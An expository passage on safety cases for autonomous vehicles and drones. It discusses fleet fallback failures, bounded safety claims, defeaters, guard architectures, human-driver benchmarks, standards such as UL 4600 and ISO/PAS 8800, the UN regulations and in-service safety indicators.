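Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it declined to give numbers. A California law has since required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

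The alert does for the fleet what a Simplex monitor does for one car, and it too has to trigger while the fallback still works. Clearing hundreds of cars from the streets takes time, so Waymo needs to start before its assistants are fully occupied. Marking the region addresses the cause more directly, but it also removes some of the human checks. A car set to expect dark signals might misclassify a working signal as dark, for instance when the sun is behind the signal.

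Both changes also apply only to power failures, which create other difficulties. Police had to direct traffic at some of the dark junctions, for example, and one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls was for cars that mishandled such directions.

### When stopping is the hazard

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police said a "system failure" was the cause (Reuters, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops, that some passengers were stranded on an expressway, and that there were minor collisions but no injuries. Some passengers could not get out for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026).

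Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car on a quiet street, but on an expressway a stationary car is itself a hazard. Moving can also be wrong, as Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre showed. The right fallback depends on the situation, so a car that fails to interpret its surroundings correctly may also choose the wrong fallback. Aircraft have even fewer options, since most cannot stop in the air, and a drone that can hover still needs enough charge to reach somewhere it may land.

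Fleets make this worse because their failures are not independent. If each of 829 cars had a separate 1% chance of getting stuck, about eight would be stuck at once and a few tow trucks could deal with them, but a shared event can stop hundreds. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars stalled in a traffic jam and several ran out of battery (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Neither report mentions a shortage of remote assistants, so more staff might not have prevented either event. Developers would also need to limit how many cars enter an area that all of them may have to leave at once.

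## What can a safety case claim when unknown cases remain?

Even after testing, analysing and safeguarding a machine, a developer cannot list the hazards that everyone has missed. A safety case for a learned controller on open streets therefore cannot establish that no hazardous behaviour remains. It can support a narrower claim if the developer specifies the claim's limits.

### A bounded claim

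Consider again the delivery drone that has to abort its landing when a person is on the pad. The claim "the drone never lands on anyone" covers every garden, all weather and every future version of the software, and one accident would refute it. A bounded claim might read:

> The drone, running release 7 of the landing controller in daylight and dry weather on pads we have surveyed, fails to abort safely in fewer than one in 1,000 landings with a person on the pad. Our trials support this with 95% confidence, if the lens is clear and people use their gardens as they did in the recordings we studied. If we find that either condition does not hold, we will stop garden landings until we have reviewed the claim.

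The release number matters because retraining can change the network's behaviour anywhere. The last sentence matters because the conditions are the developer's best guesses, and what the drones do should change if a guess proves wrong.

Outsiders can also use the numbers to judge whether the claim is good enough. Suppose the company makes 10,000 landings a day and a person is on the pad in one landing out of 500. That is 20 such landings a day, so the claim allows up to one failure every 50 days. The claim could be true and well supported and still not justify the service. The company would then need a lower failure rate or another safeguard, such as rotors that stop on contact.

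### An example argument

A short argument for the drone's claim could have four parts.

1. The controller detects people and aborts. It did so in all 3,200 trial landings with a volunteer or a dummy on the pad, and the 3/p rule requires only 3,000.
2. The trials resemble real deliveries. The team matched the light, the pads and people's positions to recordings of 50,000 deliveries.
3. Aborting is safe. Before each descent, the drone checks that it has enough charge to reach a second pad by a permitted route.
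4. The drone stays within the stated conditions. It measures light and rain, and does not descend if either is outside the limits.

Real safety cases limit their claims in a similar way. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, the vision-language driving model discussed earlier. Its top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but only in a particular simulator, with a camera as the sensor and with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly, so the claim does not cover real streets.

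The claim may be too broad even for a simulator, since SimLingo did much worse on slightly changed routes in tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues. However, Yu and colleagues were mainly concerned with whether the model rejects dangerous instructions from users.

### Attacking the argument with defeaters

A defeater is a reason an argument might fail, and engineers usually write it as a sentence beginning with "unless". Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, give the example of a drone that has enough battery charge for its flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. They collected defeaters from the published literature and their own work on drones, and sorted them into seven kinds. Each kind suggests a way to challenge the landing argument.

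| Kind of defeater | The argument holds unless… |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | the team landed 80 times on each of 40 people or dummies and counted 3,200 independent trials |
| Context | the battery warms the damp air around the lens and fogs it during the descent |
| Evidence | everyone in the trials was standing, and a child lies down on a real pad |
| Requirements | the rule covers people on the pad but not someone about to run onto it |
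| Structure | one computer runs both the detector and the charge check, and a fault disables both |
| Adversary | someone shines a laser into the camera |
| Uncertainty | something happens that nobody has thought of |

The logical fallacy would weaken the statistical claim the most. If the detector's mistakes depend on what a person looks like, repeated landings on the same person add little evidence. The trial would then be closer to 40 independent tests, which support only a failure rate below about 7%, some 70 times the claimed limit. The team would have to recruit far more people or publish the higher figure.

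Developers can also answer a defeater by narrowing the claim, but only if the machine can observe the new limit. They can exclude rain, for example, because the drone can measure it and stay grounded. Excluding children who are lying down would leave them in just as much danger, because the drone cannot keep them from lying down.

Evidence cannot remove the last defeater in the table, which Gohar and colleagues call ontological, meaning that it concerns things nobody has identified yet. It applies to every argument about an open environment. A developer can only limit the harm in advance and watch for signs that something is missing from the argument.

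The taxonomy is based on six safety arguments from ten papers, because companies publish few such arguments. Nobody has yet tested the taxonomy with users. Gohar and colleagues also warn that reviewers who follow fixed categories may become less inventive, which would be most harmful with new kinds of failure.

### Trusting the guards instead of the network

Reviewers can challenge an argument about conventional software by asking how the software works, and for critical components, engineers expect to understand this almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider such understanding infeasible for learned components, because developers arrive at the components' behaviour by experiment.

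Aircraft makers can claim failure rates that no test could demonstrate because they understand their systems. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, n hours of testing without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. A new type of aircraft flies relatively little in its first year, so a claim for that year might have to cover only 100,000 hours, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's record then supports a claim for the second, when more aircraft are in service.

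Most of the confidence in this calculation comes from the engineers' understanding of the system. Under the least favourable assumptions, if they start out 95% confident that the system is free of faults, it has about a 96% chance of running without failure for the next 10n hours. If they start at 50%, that chance is only about 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that this reasoning may not apply at all to systems with learned components.

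They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, as in the Simplex arrangement. A guard may use some machine learning if a still simpler guard protects against its failures, with the simplest guard built by conventional engineering.

Their main difficulty is that a guard on a car has to detect other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning too. They suggest using different kinds of perception in parallel and dividing the operational design domain into much smaller ones. They also accept that some evidence about the learned component itself will be necessary. Their approach suits the drone's charge check better than pedestrian detection, because the charge check needs only a battery reading and a map.

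### Comparing machines with human drivers

Many developers instead base their safety arguments on results. In a paper that BMW Group published, carmakers and suppliers aim to demonstrate a "positive risk balance" compared with average human driving. This approach is attractive because the public cares about injuries, and injuries per mile can be measured even when nobody understands the network.

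Waymo bases its release decisions on more than crash rates. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) treat Waymo's decision that a system is ready as an assessment of the residual risk of deploying it. The paper's journal version lists 12 readiness criteria, on subjects such as system safety and cybersecurity.

The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. The United Nations rules use a "competent and careful" driver, who is harder to match than an average one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a much higher target, 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, which they describe as widely accepted. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenth of Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them.

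The United Nations benchmark suggests that this target is less widely accepted than they say. The target would also be almost impossible to demonstrate by driving. Showing a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or about 130 years at Waymo's current pace.

Koopman argues that no average is enough to show that a system is safe. Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 100 people, 20 of them pedestrians, and robotaxis driving the same distance would kill 60, 35 of them pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 75%. Koopman regards such a transfer of risk to vulnerable people as a safety problem even when total deaths fall. He also argues that a good record does not excuse a robotaxi's negligent driving on a particular occasion, just as it would not excuse a person who drove through a red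 light.

On this view, a company has to manage residual risk for as long as the machine operates, by investigating surprises, correcting their causes and restricting the service in the meantime. Koopman seems right about known defects. Waymo's low injury rate is a good reason to want its cars on the road, but the company cannot use that rate to decide whether to keep driving near schools while its cars are passing stopped buses.

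### Detecting what is new

In their study, the National Academies give a technical reason for continuous management. They argue that a machine in an open world must detect new things and respond sensibly to them. Its developers must then collect data on each one, retrain the perception system and adjust the controller. A safety case written as if the system were finished on release day leaves out this work.

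Detecting unknown cases is the least reliable step, because a network tends to learn only the features its training task requires. The Academies cite a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. A novelty detector can miss a new kind of object for a similar reason. If every vehicle in the training data had wheels, training did not require the network to learn a feature for wheels, so it may represent a tracked vehicle as an ordinary van. A detector that compares these representations would then miss the difference. More varied data help, but nobody can guarantee that they include every way in which a future object might differ.

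The Academies conclude that perception systems built this way will never be perfect, and that the rest of the machine has to allow for their errors. For example, if a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and move closer until it can see better. This works for objects nobody has listed, provided the car registers its own uncertainty.

### What the rules ask about unknown cases

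For cars, ISO 21448 requires the argument about unknown hazardous scenarios described earlier. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this requirement to learned components. It calls for developers to argue that a component's remaining errors do not create unreasonable risk, and to examine the data used to develop it. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement to publish than a full ISO standard.

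UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Koopman led the drafting of its first edition, and the third appeared in 2023. According to the National Academies, it requires developers to support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning, in a safety case that keeps evolving. UL 4600 sets no passing score for driving. Each of these three documents is binding only if a law or contract makes it so.

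The United Nations rules give similar ideas legal force. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful person. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on strict tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes the draft similarly.

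This is a reasonable way to deal with unknown cases, since a fixed list of tests can contain only known ones. But officials must then judge whether an argument is good enough, which is difficult. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers, lawyers, regulators and the public need a common understanding of "safety" and "risk" before they can agree on what to expect.

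The rules come in two forms, which has caused some confusion about when they apply. Regulation No. 185, the version for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations' formal notice, dated 30 July 2026, gives those countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote, which cannot be true of Regulation No. 185.

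The other version is a global technical regulation, which each country has to put into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for guidance to help officials interpret the rules. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

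Aviation is further behind. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not responded to public comments as of September 2026. In June, EASA extended its separate concept paper to controllers that learn by trial and error and to more advanced automation.

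A joint standard for learned components in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what the standard lacks for trial-and-error learning is due in June 2027.

Earlier technical work shows which problems these documents have to resolve. EASA worked with the company Daedalean on a neural network that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) concluded that nobody can guarantee a network's performance on new data unless those data come from the distribution that the developers planned for. An edge case may fall outside that distribution, so the aircraft needs a monitor that checks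 the network's inputs. For NASA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) listed the kinds of evidence a regulator should want in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, but left open how much would be sufficient.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement taken in service and compared with a threshold fixed beforehand, to test a claim or assumption in the safety case. UL 4600 makes such indicators part of the safety case. A count of on-time deliveries would not qualify, because no safety argument depends on punctuality.

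For the drone, reviewers could watch recordings of landing attempts with a person on the pad and count how often it failed to abort. At 20 such attempts a day, 1,000 take 50 days. If the true failure rate were right at the claim's limit, about one failure would be expected in that time, and four or more would occur only about 2% of the time. Four failures in 50 days would therefore be strong evidence against the claim.

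But no company should wait for its drones to fall on four people, because indicators that test the assumptions can give a warning before anyone is hurt. The thresholds in this table are invented.

| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The lens is clear | Descents with blurred images | More than one in 1,000 |
| The trials resemble real gardens | People in positions the trials did not include | The first case |
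| The controller detects people early | Aborts that begin below 5 metres | More than one abort in 100 |
| An aborting drone can reach another pad | Charge left on arrival | The first arrival below the reserve |

An indicator also needs information from a source other than the component it tests. The landing controller's own count of the people it detected, for example, would leave out anyone it missed.

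### When to withdraw a claim

A single failure does not refute a claim of "fewer than one in 1,000", but a developer may have to withdraw such a claim before the failure count exceeds its limit, because an event can show that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose a drone aborts, flies around a closed area and reaches its second pad with almost no charge left. Nobody is hurt and the failure count is still zero. But the claim depended on the charge check covering the permitted route, and the check evidently did not cover it.

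A new software release, a new kind of site, or a failure that returns after a correction should also suspend the claim until someone has checked that the old evidence still applies. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in November 2026, which undermined the claim that the June update had solved the problem, regardless of the rate per mile.

The drone company can withdraw a claim without grounding its whole fleet. It could keep delivering to fenced depots, where a different claim applies. It should write down the triggers for withdrawal before the service begins, because a company with paying customers has a strong incentive to explain away an awkward event.

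### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The same incentive affects how companies write safety cases. Leveson has argued that engineers who must show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could be unsafe. The best-known example is the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people on board. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Gohar and colleagues cite this review as evidence that flawed safety cases have contributed to accidents.

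Reviewers searching for defeaters succeed by finding holes in the safety argument rather than by supporting it. The search works poorly if the people who wrote the argument do it themselves or treat it as a formality. Gohar and colleagues note that some organisations carry out only one round, and that the results depend on the reviewers' judgement and creativity. Language models can generate more defeaters, but they also generate false ones. A company would do better to pay outsiders for each serious hole they find and to let them see the evidence left out of the argument.

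The criticism is a good reason to distrust a safety case that no hostile reviewer has examined. It is a weaker reason to return to fixed tests, because developers can tune a machine to pass them and the tests leave out unknown cases altogether. It is still unclear how much a structured search for defeaters reduces the bias. Researchers could measure this by planting known flaws in several safety cases and comparing how many flaws reviewers find with and without the taxonomy.
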